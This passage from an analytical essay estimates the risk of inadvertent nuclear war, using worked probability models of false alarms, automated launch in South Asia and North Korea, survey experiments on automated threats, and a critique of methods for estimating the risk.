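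A leader who has no time to act before impact cannot launch on a false warning, even though the share of unresolved alarms in the timing formula, exp(−w/y), rises toward 100 percent as decision time falls toward zero. NTI thinks it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile did. In that case, a false alarm would be exposed when the expected impact time passed without an explosion. Short flight times become dangerous mainly when a state arranges to launch without asking its leader.

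For this reason, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004), in *When early warning is no warning*, proposed that India and Pakistan agree not to install early-warning systems. They argued that such systems would have no significant use in South Asia and would increase the danger of inadvertent war. In the formula, a state without missile-warning sensors has a λ of zero for alarms from those sensors, though it can still mistake other events for an attack.

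### Real missiles and mistaken warheads

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, the missile flew at 2.5 to 3 times the speed of sound, turned northwest after 70 to 80 kilometers and crashed near Mian Channu. Pakistani officials gave its total flight time as 6 minutes 46 seconds, including 3 minutes 46 seconds in Pakistani airspace.

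The missile was real, so no sensor had failed, but the officers had no explanation for it. India took almost two days to acknowledge the launch, according to ISSI, a research institute in Islamabad, so only the impact could settle the matter within minutes. An alarm of that kind is always unresolved at the deadline, however efficient the staff are. Pakistan did not retaliate, but the circumstances were favorable. The Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* notes that the misfire came at a time of relative calm. It also reports that an unnamed Pakistani official described the missile as nuclear-capable.

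Three years later, in May 2025, India used the same type of missile during a conflict to strike the Nur Khan airbase in Rawalpindi, one of 11 Pakistani installations it targeted. Rana Sanaullah, an aide to Pakistan's prime minister, later claimed that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025). His claim is weak evidence for an exact figure because he is a politician describing a danger to his own country. If the figure is right, 81 to 87 percent of such alarms would remain unresolved in the time available, using the same 3.5 minutes.

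A conventional war therefore causes more alarms, an increase that the American records do not reflect. When missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, officers could mistake any conventional missile for a nuclear attack. If they had a 1 percent chance of making that mistake at each of the 11 installations, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 10 percent.

South Asia also has more frequent crises than the superpowers had. South Asian Voices' *Enhancing Deterrence Stability on the Subcontinent* names the Kargil conflict of 1999 and the Balakot crisis of 2019 as close calls. Adding May 2025 makes three in 27 years, or one every nine, about four times the average crisis rate in the 2013 tree. Three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The Poisson method used for the American alarms gives a range from one crisis every three years to one every 44, and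 counting lesser confrontations would give a higher rate.

### North Korea's automatic clause

North Korea's Supreme People's Assembly passed a law on nuclear policy on 8 September 2022, according to IFANS's *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear use, with one provision for his absence. If an attack endangers the command and control of the nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

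Experts read the clause as a sign that Kim fears an attempt to kill him, according to *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, a Reuters analysis reprinted by Lincoln Daily News. Kim had complained about Kill Chain, South Korea's plan to strike first if a North Korean attack looks imminent.

"Automatically" could also mean that officers launch under standing orders. Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, another Reuters report, discusses the possibility that Kim would delegate launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis, which analysts warned could raise the chance of a catastrophic miscalculation. The launch probability (q) is 1 if a machine fires, but it could be lower if an officer has to act, because he might hesitate. He would, however, have less information than Kim and more to fear from disobeying.

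In May 2026, IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* reported that a revised constitution now orders an automatic strike if Kim dies. The sentence it quotes is almost identical to the one in the 2022 law, so the report is weak evidence of a new policy. The fear behind the clause may well have grown. Andrei Lankov, a professor at Kookmin University in Seoul, told the outlet that North Korea's leaders "must now be terrified" after American and Israeli attacks eliminated much of Iran's leadership. The constitution reappeared online in November 2026, and *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that it strengthens Kim's authority over the nuclear forces. A ruler who insists on personal control seems unlikely to want a machine that launches without him, except after his death.

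North Korea's clause has a much looser condition than Dead Hand. On most accounts, the Soviet system required signs of a nuclear explosion as well as a loss of contact with the leadership. The North Korean clause requires only that an attack place command and control "in danger", and the law covers conventional attacks too. A war would be inadvertent in the sense used here if Kim's officers launched because they mistook a conventional US bombing of his command posts, or a power failure, for a nuclear attack. It would not be inadvertent if they launched knowing that the bombing was conventional.

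Launching "immediately" also gives up an advantage. A state that expects some of its missiles to survive can wait after losing contact with its leader, because it doesn't have to launch before incoming missiles land. Suppose a crisis cuts contact with Kim twice by accident, and each outage lasts 20 minutes on average. If the durations are exponentially distributed, 61 percent of outages outlast a ten-minute wait, but only 5 percent outlast an hour. Officers who launched as soon as contact failed would start a war in every such crisis, or once every five years if crises come that often. Waiting an hour would reduce that to about once in 50 years.

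### An illustrative case

The following case combines these changes. Its values are assumptions, chosen to be easy to vary, and do not describe any particular country.

Suppose a weaker state has 20 alarms a year that could pass for an attack, about a seventh of the number of American conferences on possible threats. It has a 30-day crisis every five years, and its leaders would never launch on a warning outside a crisis. They have five minutes to decide, which is generous for South Asia, and resolving an alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average.

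A 30-day crisis brings an average of 20 × 30/365 alarms, or 1.64. With one crisis every five years, that is 0.33 crisis alarms a year. After five minutes, exp(−5/3.5), or 24 percent, are still unresolved, which leaves 0.079 a year. If leaders launch on 5 percent of these, the risk is about 0.4 percent a year. If the state launches automatically on every alarm still unresolved at the deadline, the risk is 1 − exp(−0.079), or about 7.6 percent a year.

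Over 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be 18 percent with leaders deciding and 98 percent with automatic launch.

The 7.6 percent figure comes from spreading the crisis alarms evenly over the years. Counting by crisis instead gives a 33 percent chance of a mistaken launch in each crisis, which works out to about 6.5 percent a year. This figure is lower because two unresolved alarms in the same crisis can start only one war. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

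| Decision time (minutes) | Alarms unresolved | Yearly risk, leaders launch on 5% | Yearly risk, automatic launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 51% | 0.8% | 16% |
| 5 | 24% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.09% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.005% | 0.1% |

Automation multiplies the risk by roughly 20 in every row because it raises the launch probability from 5 to 100 percent. The time available to check a warning matters just as much, since a state with automatic launch and 20 minutes to check has a lower risk than one whose leaders decide within five minutes.

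Two assumptions lower the machine's estimated risk. The first is that it waits the full five minutes before launching. If it launched as soon as an alarm appeared, every crisis alarm would lead to a launch and the yearly risk would be 28 percent. The second is that it operates only during crises. If it were left on permanently, it would receive 4.8 unresolved alarms a year and launch by mistake about every 11 weeks. No government could accept that, so a permanent system would need much stronger evidence than a single unresolved alarm.

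A similar assumption lowers the estimated risk from leaders. If they launched on one in 1,000 unresolved alarms during calm periods, that would add about 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk, more than the risk of their launching in a crisis.

### Can faster checking replace human refusal?

A defender of automation could object that the comparison gives the machine the same 3.5 minutes as a human staff. A computer that compares every sensor at once might identify most false alarms in seconds. It would then have so few unresolved alarms that launching on all of them could be safer than relying on a slower staff that has more unresolved alarms but refuses to launch on most of them.

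To find the break-even point, let y be the mean resolution time of the human staff and y′ that of the machine. The risks are equal when

exp(−w/y′) = q × exp(−w/y)

Taking logarithms and dividing by w gives

1/y′ = 1/y + ln(1/q)/w

With w = 5, y = 3.5 and q = 0.05, the right side is 0.286 + 0.599, or 0.885, so y′ is about 1.1 minutes. A machine that takes longer on average leaves the state worse off than its leaders did. The less often those leaders launched, the faster the machine must be. If they launched half the time, an average of 2.4 minutes would be fast enough. If they launched one time in a hundred, the machine would need to average 50 seconds. With only 2.3 minutes of decision time and q again at 0.05, it would need to average 38 seconds.

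If the machine resolves alarms in one minute on average, the share left unresolved falls to 0.7 percent and the automated risk falls to about 0.2 percent a year. This is half the original human risk, so the defense holds under its own assumptions.

It depends, however, on the machine eventually explaining every false alarm. Suppose that 1 percent have a cause it can never identify, such as a fault that misleads all its sensors in the same way. The unresolved share becomes

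0.01 + 0.99 × exp(−5/1) = 0.017

and the risk rises to about 0.55 percent, above the human 0.4 percent. At a mean of one minute, the advantage disappears once about one false alarm in 190 is impossible to explain. Above 1.2 percent, no speed is enough, because the inexplicable alarms alone would cause more launches than the leaders did.

It is hard to test whether a real machine could stay below that limit. A state with 20 alarms a year would need about 15 years to collect 300. Even if none of those were inexplicable, they would only just rule out a rate of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, point out that designers also lack real data on nuclear war to train such a system. They add that AI's ability to process large amounts of information is less useful against an adversary with a small arsenal, because there is less data to process.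 This would apply more to India and Pakistan than to North Korea, whose main adversary has thousands of warheads.

A bigger weakness of the defense is that it compares a fast machine with a slow staff. A state that owns the machine can use it to check alarms and still leave the launch decision to its leaders. With y at one minute and leaders who launch on 5 percent of unresolved alarms, the risk is about 0.01 percent a year, or 0.03 percent if 1 percent of alarms are inexplicable. Even if the leaders deferred to the machine and launched on half of the unresolved alarms, the risk would be half that of automated launch. Faster checking is therefore a good argument for automating the checks, but the argument for automating the launch has to rest on deterrence.

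### Several states at once

Rates of mistaken launches add across states, so two states like the one in the example have a combined risk of about 0.8 percent a year if leaders decide in both, 8 percent if one automates and 15 percent if both do. Rivals have their crises at the same time, so the danger is concentrated in a few weeks. During a single 30-day crisis, the chance of a mistaken launch is 33 percent if one side has automated and 55 percent if both have.

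One state's decision to automate launch can account for most of the total risk. The 2013 tree gives a mean of 0.02 mistaken launches a year for the United States and Russia together, or a 2.0 percent chance of at least one. Adding a weaker state raises that chance to 2.4 percent if its leaders decide whether to launch, and to 9.4 percent if launch is automatic. These totals combine different assumptions, because the leaders in the tree are much readier to launch than the weaker state's leaders. If the weaker state's leaders had a launch probability of one-half, that state's risk with leaders deciding would rise to about 4 percent, and automation would make less difference.

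Adding the states' rates also treats the states as separate, though one state's launch could trigger another's system. Suppose state A has the slow automatic system from the example, with 0.079 mistaken launches a year. State C has a better one, with a mean resolution time of one minute and 0.0022 mistaken launches a year from its own false alarms. If there is a 10 percent chance that C's system classifies A's missiles or their explosions as an attack on C, A's mistakes cause 0.0079 launches by C a year. That is more than three times the rate from C's own false alarms, and C cannot reduce it by having fewer false alarms.

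As in Bereanu's loop, such a trigger brings in another country without making the first launch more likely. Two automated states have two possible triggers, one in each direction. If all nine nuclear-armed states automated, there would be 72.

States can also affect each other before anyone launches. If C switches on its system whenever A goes on alert, as well as in its own crises, C may spend twice as long exposed to false alarms.

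### Setting the added risk against deterrence

Baum and colleagues describe the same trade-off for forces on high alert. Being ready to launch on short notice may discourage an attack, but it also makes a mistaken launch more likely, and the better policy depends on which danger is greater. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the argument that automation could let a state afraid of decapitation retaliate faster, even after losing its leaders. It notes that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have made this case for the United States. The case seems stronger for a state with few weapons and one indispensable leader.

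Let A be the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack on the state if it does not automate, and s the fraction by which automation reduces that chance. If the two kinds of war are equally harmful, automation lowers the total risk only if

s × A > added risk of a mistaken launch

The table applies this to the example. In each row, the machine and the leaders check at the same speed, so the added risk comes only from removing the leaders' chance to refuse.

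| Checking of alarms | Added yearly risk | Cut needed if A is 1% a year | Cut needed if A is 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 3.5 minutes | 7.2 points | Impossible | 72% |
| Mean of 1 minute | 0.21 points | 21% | 2% |
| Mean of 1 minute, 1% never explained | 0.52 points | 52% | 5% |

With slow checking, automation can't lower the total risk unless the chance of attack is above 7.2 percent a year, or about one attack in 14 years. Suppose A is 1 percent, or about one chance in ten over a decade. Even if automation eliminated deliberate attack, it would then remove one percentage point of risk and add about seven. With fast checking, automation could lower the total risk for a state in real danger of attack, if it deterred the state's enemies at all.

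That calculation is from the state's own point of view. The state's neighbors share the risk of a mistaken launch but are no safer from attack, so they may reach the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

Automation could also raise A. An adversary might try to disable the system at the start of a crisis, perhaps through its software. *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cites war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who had a cyber exploit against the opponent's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit went on to launch a nuclear attack.

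### Do automated threats make others back down?

There is very little evidence on the size of s. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments on the related question of whether an automated nuclear threat is better at making an opponent give way. The logic comes from the game of chicken, where a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Similarly, automating a suicidal threat removes the chance that a leader will lose his nerve before carrying it out.

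The scenario was set in 2030. Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

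Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should cross it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake if NATO did not cross the line. The second study dropped the sentence stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because such strong wording might have produced the effect by itself.

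| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 British citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024 | 117 British members of Parliament, October 2024 |
| Versions compared | Each person got one | Each person got one | Each member got both, in random order |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher | No significant difference |
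| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of mistaken use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Members of Parliament put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, yet they were less willing to cross the line when a machine controlled the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have felt less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system that nobody can bargain with, or may have thought that an automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

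It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from automation and how much from making an explicit threat at all. The 2025 version reports a baseline in which Putin warned NATO without mentioning nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line, an explicit threat under human control moved members by 0.39 points from that baseline, and automation added only 0.18. In the share of members who supported crossing the line, however, automation accounts for most of the change, about 9 of the 13 percentage points.

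In their article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". In the first study, between 42 and 47 percent of the public still supported crossing the line. If automation explains the difference between those figures, it cut support by roughly a tenth. If it also cut the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by the same fraction, which is a very generous assumption, the slow system in the example would be worthwhile only if the chance of attack was at least 72 percent a year. For the fast system, the chance would have to be at least about 2 percent, or about 5 percent with the inexplicable alarms included.

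Even this is a stretch, because the scenario concerned a large power using threats to protect a conquest, while a weaker state usually wants to stop an enemy from striking first. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that leaders without secure forces might expect automation to deter such a strike, but they did not test this. Survey opinions are also an imperfect guide to what a cabinet would do.

The respondents also had confirmation that the system was on, which a real adversary would lack. A government is unlikely to hand over its launch software for inspection, and if automated threats work, it has a reason to pretend that its system is on. Deterrence depends on whether the adversary believes the system is on, but the risk of a mistaken launch depends on whether it actually is. A successful bluff would therefore deter without adding any of the 7.2 points, while a secret system would add all of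 them without deterring anyone.

Schwartz and Horowitz favor making nuclear forces better able to survive a first strike, which would weaken the defensive motive for automation. They also propose a legally binding ban on automated launch, though they concede that compliance might be impossible to verify. Survivable forces would directly change the calculation for a weaker state. If its missiles and a lawful successor can survive an attack, it can wait to launch until a nuclear explosion confirms the warning, which would not happen in a false alarm.

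## Judging whether an estimate deserves belief

The 2013 tree's 90 percent range runs from 0.0002 to 0.07 inadvertent wars a year, and assuming more cautious leaders lowers its mean by a factor of almost 40. No such war has happened, so nobody can score these estimates like weather forecasts. A reader can still compare an estimate with the number of years without war and with estimates from other methods, and ask which of its conclusions would hold if the inputs were wrong.

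### What the quiet years rule out

Barrett and colleagues assumed that the warning systems worked in roughly the same way from 1975 to 2012. If the annual probability of inadvertent war was p in each of those 37 years, the chance of no war in all 37 is (1 − p)^37. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.078, so at 95 percent confidence the absence of a war rules out only annual probabilities above about 8 percent.

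Estimates that differ by a factor of 350 all pass this test:

| Estimate | Wars per year | Chance of 37 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 tree, low end of the range | 0.0002 | 99% |
| 2013 tree, leaders who refuse 99 times in 100 | 0.0005 | 98% |
| 2013 tree, median | 0.009 | 72% |
| 2013 tree, mean | 0.02 | 48% |
| 2013 tree, high end of the range | 0.07 | 7.5% |

The record slightly favors the lower estimates. Thirty-seven years without an inadvertent nuclear war are about twice as likely at an annual rate of 0.0002 as at 0.02, and it would take about 116 such years to make them ten times as likely. Extending the record to 2026 lowers the upper limit on the annual probability only from about 8 to 6 percent.

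Nearly all of those years were also calm. The tree's central count includes only one superpower crisis, which occurred in 1962, before the 37 years began. The hand calculation implies roughly one mistaken launch for every three crises, and events since 1975 provide little evidence for testing that figure. By the same standard, getting through a single crisis without war rules out only a chance of war above 95 percent per crisis.

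The comparison is also partly circular, because the tree's calm branch already uses the alarms from those 37 years. An analyst who then lowers the result because no war occurred counts some of the same evidence twice.

### Wars that would leave nobody to count them

Some failures would have removed the people who now study the record. Let N be the chance of no war in the period, and k the chance that a war would leave nobody in a position to ask the question. Among the histories in which someone does ask, the share without a war is

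N / (N + (1 − N)(1 − k))

At a rate of 0.1 wars a year, the probability of 37 years without a war is 2.5 percent, so a quiet record would normally be strong evidence against that rate. The evidence is weaker if a war might have left no one to make the estimate. If the probability of that, k, is 0.9, then 20 percent of the histories with survivors would be quiet at the same rate, and the evidence becomes weak. The 95 percent upper limit on the annual probability of war rises from about 8 percent to 9 percent if k is 0.5, and to 13 percent if k is 0.9. If k is 1, a quiet record rules out no rate, because survivors could not have any other record.

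Survivors could remember many near misses even if war had been very likely, so the many near misses of the Cold War do not rule out a high risk, contrary to what some people argue. If serious alarms came twice a year and half of them caused a war, survivors would remember about one near miss a year. They would remember about the same number if alarms came once a year and almost never caused a war.

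This bias is much smaller for the earlier steps on the path to a launch. If leaders launched in a third of the cases that reached them, people would still survive to record the other two-thirds. Records of how often the staff passed an alarm upward are therefore nearly free of the bias, which is another reason to break the path into steps.

### Hellman's 1 percent a year

Martin Hellman, the Stanford engineer whose crisis figures went into the 2013 tree, estimates the overall risk with a much shorter argument. His papers of 2008 and 2011 called for a full quantitative risk analysis, but in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman 2020) he prefers to bracket the annual risk by powers of ten. He considers 10 percent almost surely too high, because it would make the chance of surviving 60 years less than 1 in 500. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low, because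 it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale nuclear war. That leaves 1 percent, by which he means roughly 0.3 to 3 percent.

The historical record is evidence against the bracket's upper end of 10 percent a year, but it can't rule out rates below the lower end of 0.1 percent, because at 0.1 percent there would be a 94 percent chance of 60 years without nuclear war. The lower end therefore depends on judgment about how dangerous past crises were. Hellman says he has informally polled about 1,000 people and that the vast majority agreed with both limits. Agreement among people who have read about the same crises is weak evidence for either limit.

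A rough calculation from the frequency of crises shows how much depends on that judgment. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence since 1955, with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the only crisis of its severity. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in that crisis between one in three and even. Dividing those odds by 66 gives an annual risk of 0.5 to 0.8 percent, close to Hellman's figure. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the odds at 1 in 100, which gives an annual risk of 0.015 percent. Both men took part in the deliberations during the crisis, yet their estimates differ by a factor of at least 33.

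Hellman uses a time-invariant model, which assumes the same risk every year. He knows this is false for the past. He writes that the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than 10 percent of the total risk over the 66 years, which would make it at least 80 times as dangerous as an average month. He keeps the constant rate because nobody can say when the next such month will come. A constant rate is reasonable for estimating a long-run average, but it is of little use to a government that wants to know how dangerous the present month is.

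### Forecasts of different events

People who forecast specific crises disagree far more than the models do. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, held three workshops in 2024 on conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Each had 12 to 14 participants, including skilled forecasters, nuclear policy experts and country specialists. They read four invented crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people, and estimated the chance that it would climb from one level to the next:

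- the initial crisis
- 100 more deaths
- a nuclear alert by the adversary
- nuclear use by the adversary in the region
- nuclear use by the United States
- a nuclear attack by the adversary on a US state

Participants could also give probabilities for skipping levels. For one of the China scenarios, their estimates of the chance of reaching the top level differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis were repeated once a second, an attack on a US state would take 11 seconds on average by one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

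Multiplying probabilities explains part of this. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 percent chance gets an overall chance of 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 percent gets 1 in 10 billion. The AND gates of a fault tree magnify disagreements in the same way.

The participants also disagreed about how escalation would happen. On average, each put 70 to 75 percent of the chance of an all-out war on a single route up the escalation levels, but in every scenario different participants chose at least five different routes as the most likely. Expertise made no difference to the estimates. Kwong and colleagues therefore attribute the spread in the estimates mainly to real disagreement about escalation, and less to faults in forecasting as a method.

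Forecasters don't necessarily agree on a narrower question either. Kwong and colleagues recount that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. Their answers ranged from 0.02 percent to 0.000000005 percent.

It would be a mistake to line up all these figures as rival answers, because they concern different events:

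| Estimate | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 tree | Inadvertent war between the United States and Russia | One year | Mean of 2% |
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war from any cause | One year | About 1% |
| Samotsvety | Nuclear weapon hits London | One to three months from October 2022 | 0.02% |
| Samotsvety | Russia uses any nuclear weapon in Ukraine | One year from October 2022 | 16% |
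| Kwong and colleagues | Nuclear use after a crisis has killed 25 people | Length of the crisis | No agreed figure |

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) gave both the London and the Ukraine figures in the same update. The figures are consistent because Russia could use one nuclear weapon in Ukraine without attacking Britain. Kwong and colleagues define use even more broadly, counting a nuclear test outside a country's own territory, so an estimate for their fourth level includes explosions that kill nobody.

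The first two rows conflict if read literally, because inadvertent war is one of the causes Hellman includes and so can't be more likely than his total. Even the tree's median of 0.9 percent would leave almost nothing of that total for deliberate war. Both ranges are wide enough to remove the contradiction, but their similarity does not confirm either number.

### The dispute over near misses

Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* reports that Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, argued during the war in Ukraine that assigning a probability to nuclear strikes is meaningless because they are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency. Seth Baum replied that this objection applied to frequentist methods, which infer a probability from how often similar events have happened, but not to Bayesian ones. *What Are the Odds*, a 2013 article in the Nonproliferation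 Review, had similarly called classical statistics "woefully inadequate" for estimates from limited data.

They disagree less about practice than this suggests. Baum and his co-authors collected 60 incidents but declined to derive a probability of war from them. The remaining dispute is over whether a degree of belief about nuclear war means anything without a series of past wars to base it on.

Brookings sides with neither. It accepts that Bayesian methods help people adjust their own opinions, but objects that nothing can settle a disagreement between two people's opinions, such as Kennedy's and Bundy's. It also warns that public threats push estimates upward, while private efforts to calm a crisis go unseen. Double counting is one way threats can inflate an estimate. If a leader who plans to use nuclear weapons is twice as likely to make a threat as one who doesn't, a threat doubles the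 odds that he plans to use them. If he then repeats it four times and an analyst counts all five threats as separate evidence, the odds rise 32-fold, although the repetitions may add almost no information.

Brookings would rather list the possible paths to nuclear use and try to make each less rewarding. But a government with limited time has to choose which path to work on, and to do that it needs at least a rough judgment of which is more likely. Brookings does accept relative claims, such as that the danger is greater today than it was yesterday.

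Hellman's example of the Concorde is the best defense of using near misses to estimate risk. The Concorde's tires had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. But because no Concorde had crashed before July 2000, it looked like the safest aircraft in the world. That month, a burst tire, a ruptured tank and a fire led to a fatal crash. Someone who had counted the earlier tire failures and pierced tanks could have seen the danger.

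Counts from nuclear near misses are much less informative. Hellman suggests there was about a 25 percent chance that a Soviet submarine would have fired its nuclear torpedo in 1962. He bases this partly on the fact that one of the two officers involved wanted to fire it. A count of one out of two gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 99 percent for such a probability.

Historians may also revise how dangerous an incident seems. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that the 1983 alarm was very unlikely to end in catastrophe. At most, Soviet leaders would have sent a preliminary command that made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. He also finds no disinterested source confirming that anyone activated the leaders' nuclear terminals on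 the day of the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch, and some evidence that President Yeltsin saw one demonstrated the next day.

Oddly, in the 2013 model, learning that the 1995 alarm was less dangerous than people thought would raise the estimated risk in calm periods by about half. Barrett and colleagues treated 1995 as the one occasion on which leaders faced a serious false alarm and did not launch. If the alarm never reached that stage, there were no such occasions, and their estimator raises the mean launch probability in calm from one-third to one-half. The calm branch then rises from 0.009 to 0.013 a year.

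It is better to change the launch probability itself. If Soviet procedure was to wait for explosions, an analyst should set the probability far below one-third for Soviet leaders. The right assumption for Russia today is less clear. Its 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, though Podvig thinks Russian procedure is probably still based on the older one. A Bayesian model can include this kind of evidence, provided its author doesn't rely on a formula that only counts trials.

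### What the National Academies concluded

In 2023 the National Academies' main conclusion on methods was that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to decision-makers, and easier to explain, than estimating an absolute risk. They did not reject calculating nuclear risks, but they endorsed no overall figure. They described Hellman's bracketing as an intuitive approach that has not yet been widely tested and deserves further study.

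They also pointed out that more information can increase uncertainty, because an analysis may uncover a type of failure nobody had considered. A wider range after more research can therefore be a sign of better work.

In the second volume, published in 2024, the National Academies examined the US government's practice and found many analyses of narrow questions but few of the overall risk of nuclear war. Officials commonly relied on leaders' judgment informed by intelligence, or on a worst-case or most likely scenario. Intelligence agencies assess the adversary but, for reasons of oversight, don't analyze how the adversary's actions interact with American plans. This gap matters for inadvertent war because one side's alert can provoke the other's.

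Completeness is harder to achieve. The National Academies write that a reliable analysis must, in principle, describe every way the present could lead to the outcome. No fault tree can include every path to nuclear war, so the total from any such tree is always incomplete.

A tree can still be useful without an overall probability. *Formal risk assessments and nuclear arms control*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, suggests ranking events by likelihood when nobody can put numbers on them. Two teams with different trees can then find the branch on which they disagree. The article says there is no convincing example yet of this working in arms control.

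### Proving that an automated system is safe

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets Saltini and Pan's proposed limit of 1 in 10 million a year would take about 30 million system-years of operation without a mistaken launch. If mistaken launches occur at a rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in n years is exp(−λn). This falls to 0.05 when n is about 3/λ, or 30 million for λ = 1/10,000,000. A single mistaken launch during that period would raise the requirement to about 47 million system-years.

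Running a thousand copies would cut the wait to 30,000 years, but copies with the same software share its faults. Any major update would also restart the count.

Podvig reports that Soviet designers set an even harder target of making an unauthorized launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Hellman puts the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact at about 1 in 100 million a year. Confirming such a rate from experience alone would take 300 million years, so the figure can only have been a design goal.

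Bayesian updating doesn't remove the difficulty. A system that fails on average once in 10 million years is only about 1 percent more likely to run for ten years without failing than one that fails once in a thousand years. So anyone who trusts the system after ten years without a failure must have trusted it almost as much at the start.

Testing the parts takes far less time. Suppose there is one serious false alarm a year and three safeguards, two that each miss 1 in 1,000 false alarms and one that misses 1 in 10. If they fail independently, the risk is 1 in 10 million a year. A laboratory could show each of the first two rates with about 3,000 failure-free trials, and the third with about 30.

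The estimate is weakest where it multiplies the safeguards' separate failure rates, because this assumes that they fail independently. If one false alarm in 10,000 defeats all three safeguards at once, the risk is 1,000 times the limit, and testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this. To show that such shared failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test all three safeguards together on about 30 million realistic alarms.

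A computer could simulate that many, and simulation is a good way to find software errors, but it covers only the kinds of alarm its designers thought to include. If 1 percent of real alarms are of some other kind, and the system launches on half of those, the risk is 0.5 percent a year however well the system did in the simulation. Real faults can also be hard to recreate, as NORAD found with the circuit of June 1980.

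AI makes it harder to generalize from the cases tested. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's website, notes that people cannot be certain that an assessment is correct because these systems are opaque. The National Academies note that in deep learning a small change in the input can produce a large change in the result. A system that handles one false alarm correctly might therefore fail on another that looks almost the same to a person. The National Academies also share Schwartz and Horowitz's concern about the lack of data.

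Tests are much better at exposing a bad system than at certifying a good one. If a machine wrongly accepts 1 false alarm in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 realistic false alarms has a 95 percent chance of revealing the error at least once. A state could reject many unsafe designs this way, but a design that passed could still carry a risk far above the limit.

Human command can't meet the standard either. The years without an inadvertent nuclear war show only that its risk is below about 8 percent a year, which is nearly 800,000 times the proposed limit. A machine's lack of proof is therefore no evidence that it is worse than the people it would replace, but nobody can justify removing those people by citing a demonstrated failure rate of 1 in 10 million.

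### Comparisons that hold and comparisons that don't

The absolute risk is very uncertain, but some comparisons don't require it. Although the National Academies say that a relative risk generally has to start from an absolute one, the basic formula allows exceptions because it multiplies the rate of false alarms by the probability that leaders launch in response. If a repair halves the rate of false alarms and changes nothing else, the risk halves whether leaders launch in one case out of two or one out of a hundred, because the unknown launch probability cancels when one risk is divided by the other.

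Other changes have a clear direction but an uncertain size:

| Change | Effect on the risk | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Two more minutes to decide | × 0.14 to × 0.72 | Mean resolution time, from 1 to 6 minutes |
| Automatic launch at the deadline | × 2 to × 100 | Launch probability, from 50% to 1% |

Moving submarines away from an opponent's coast also lowers the risk in both versions of the 2013 model, though by different factors.

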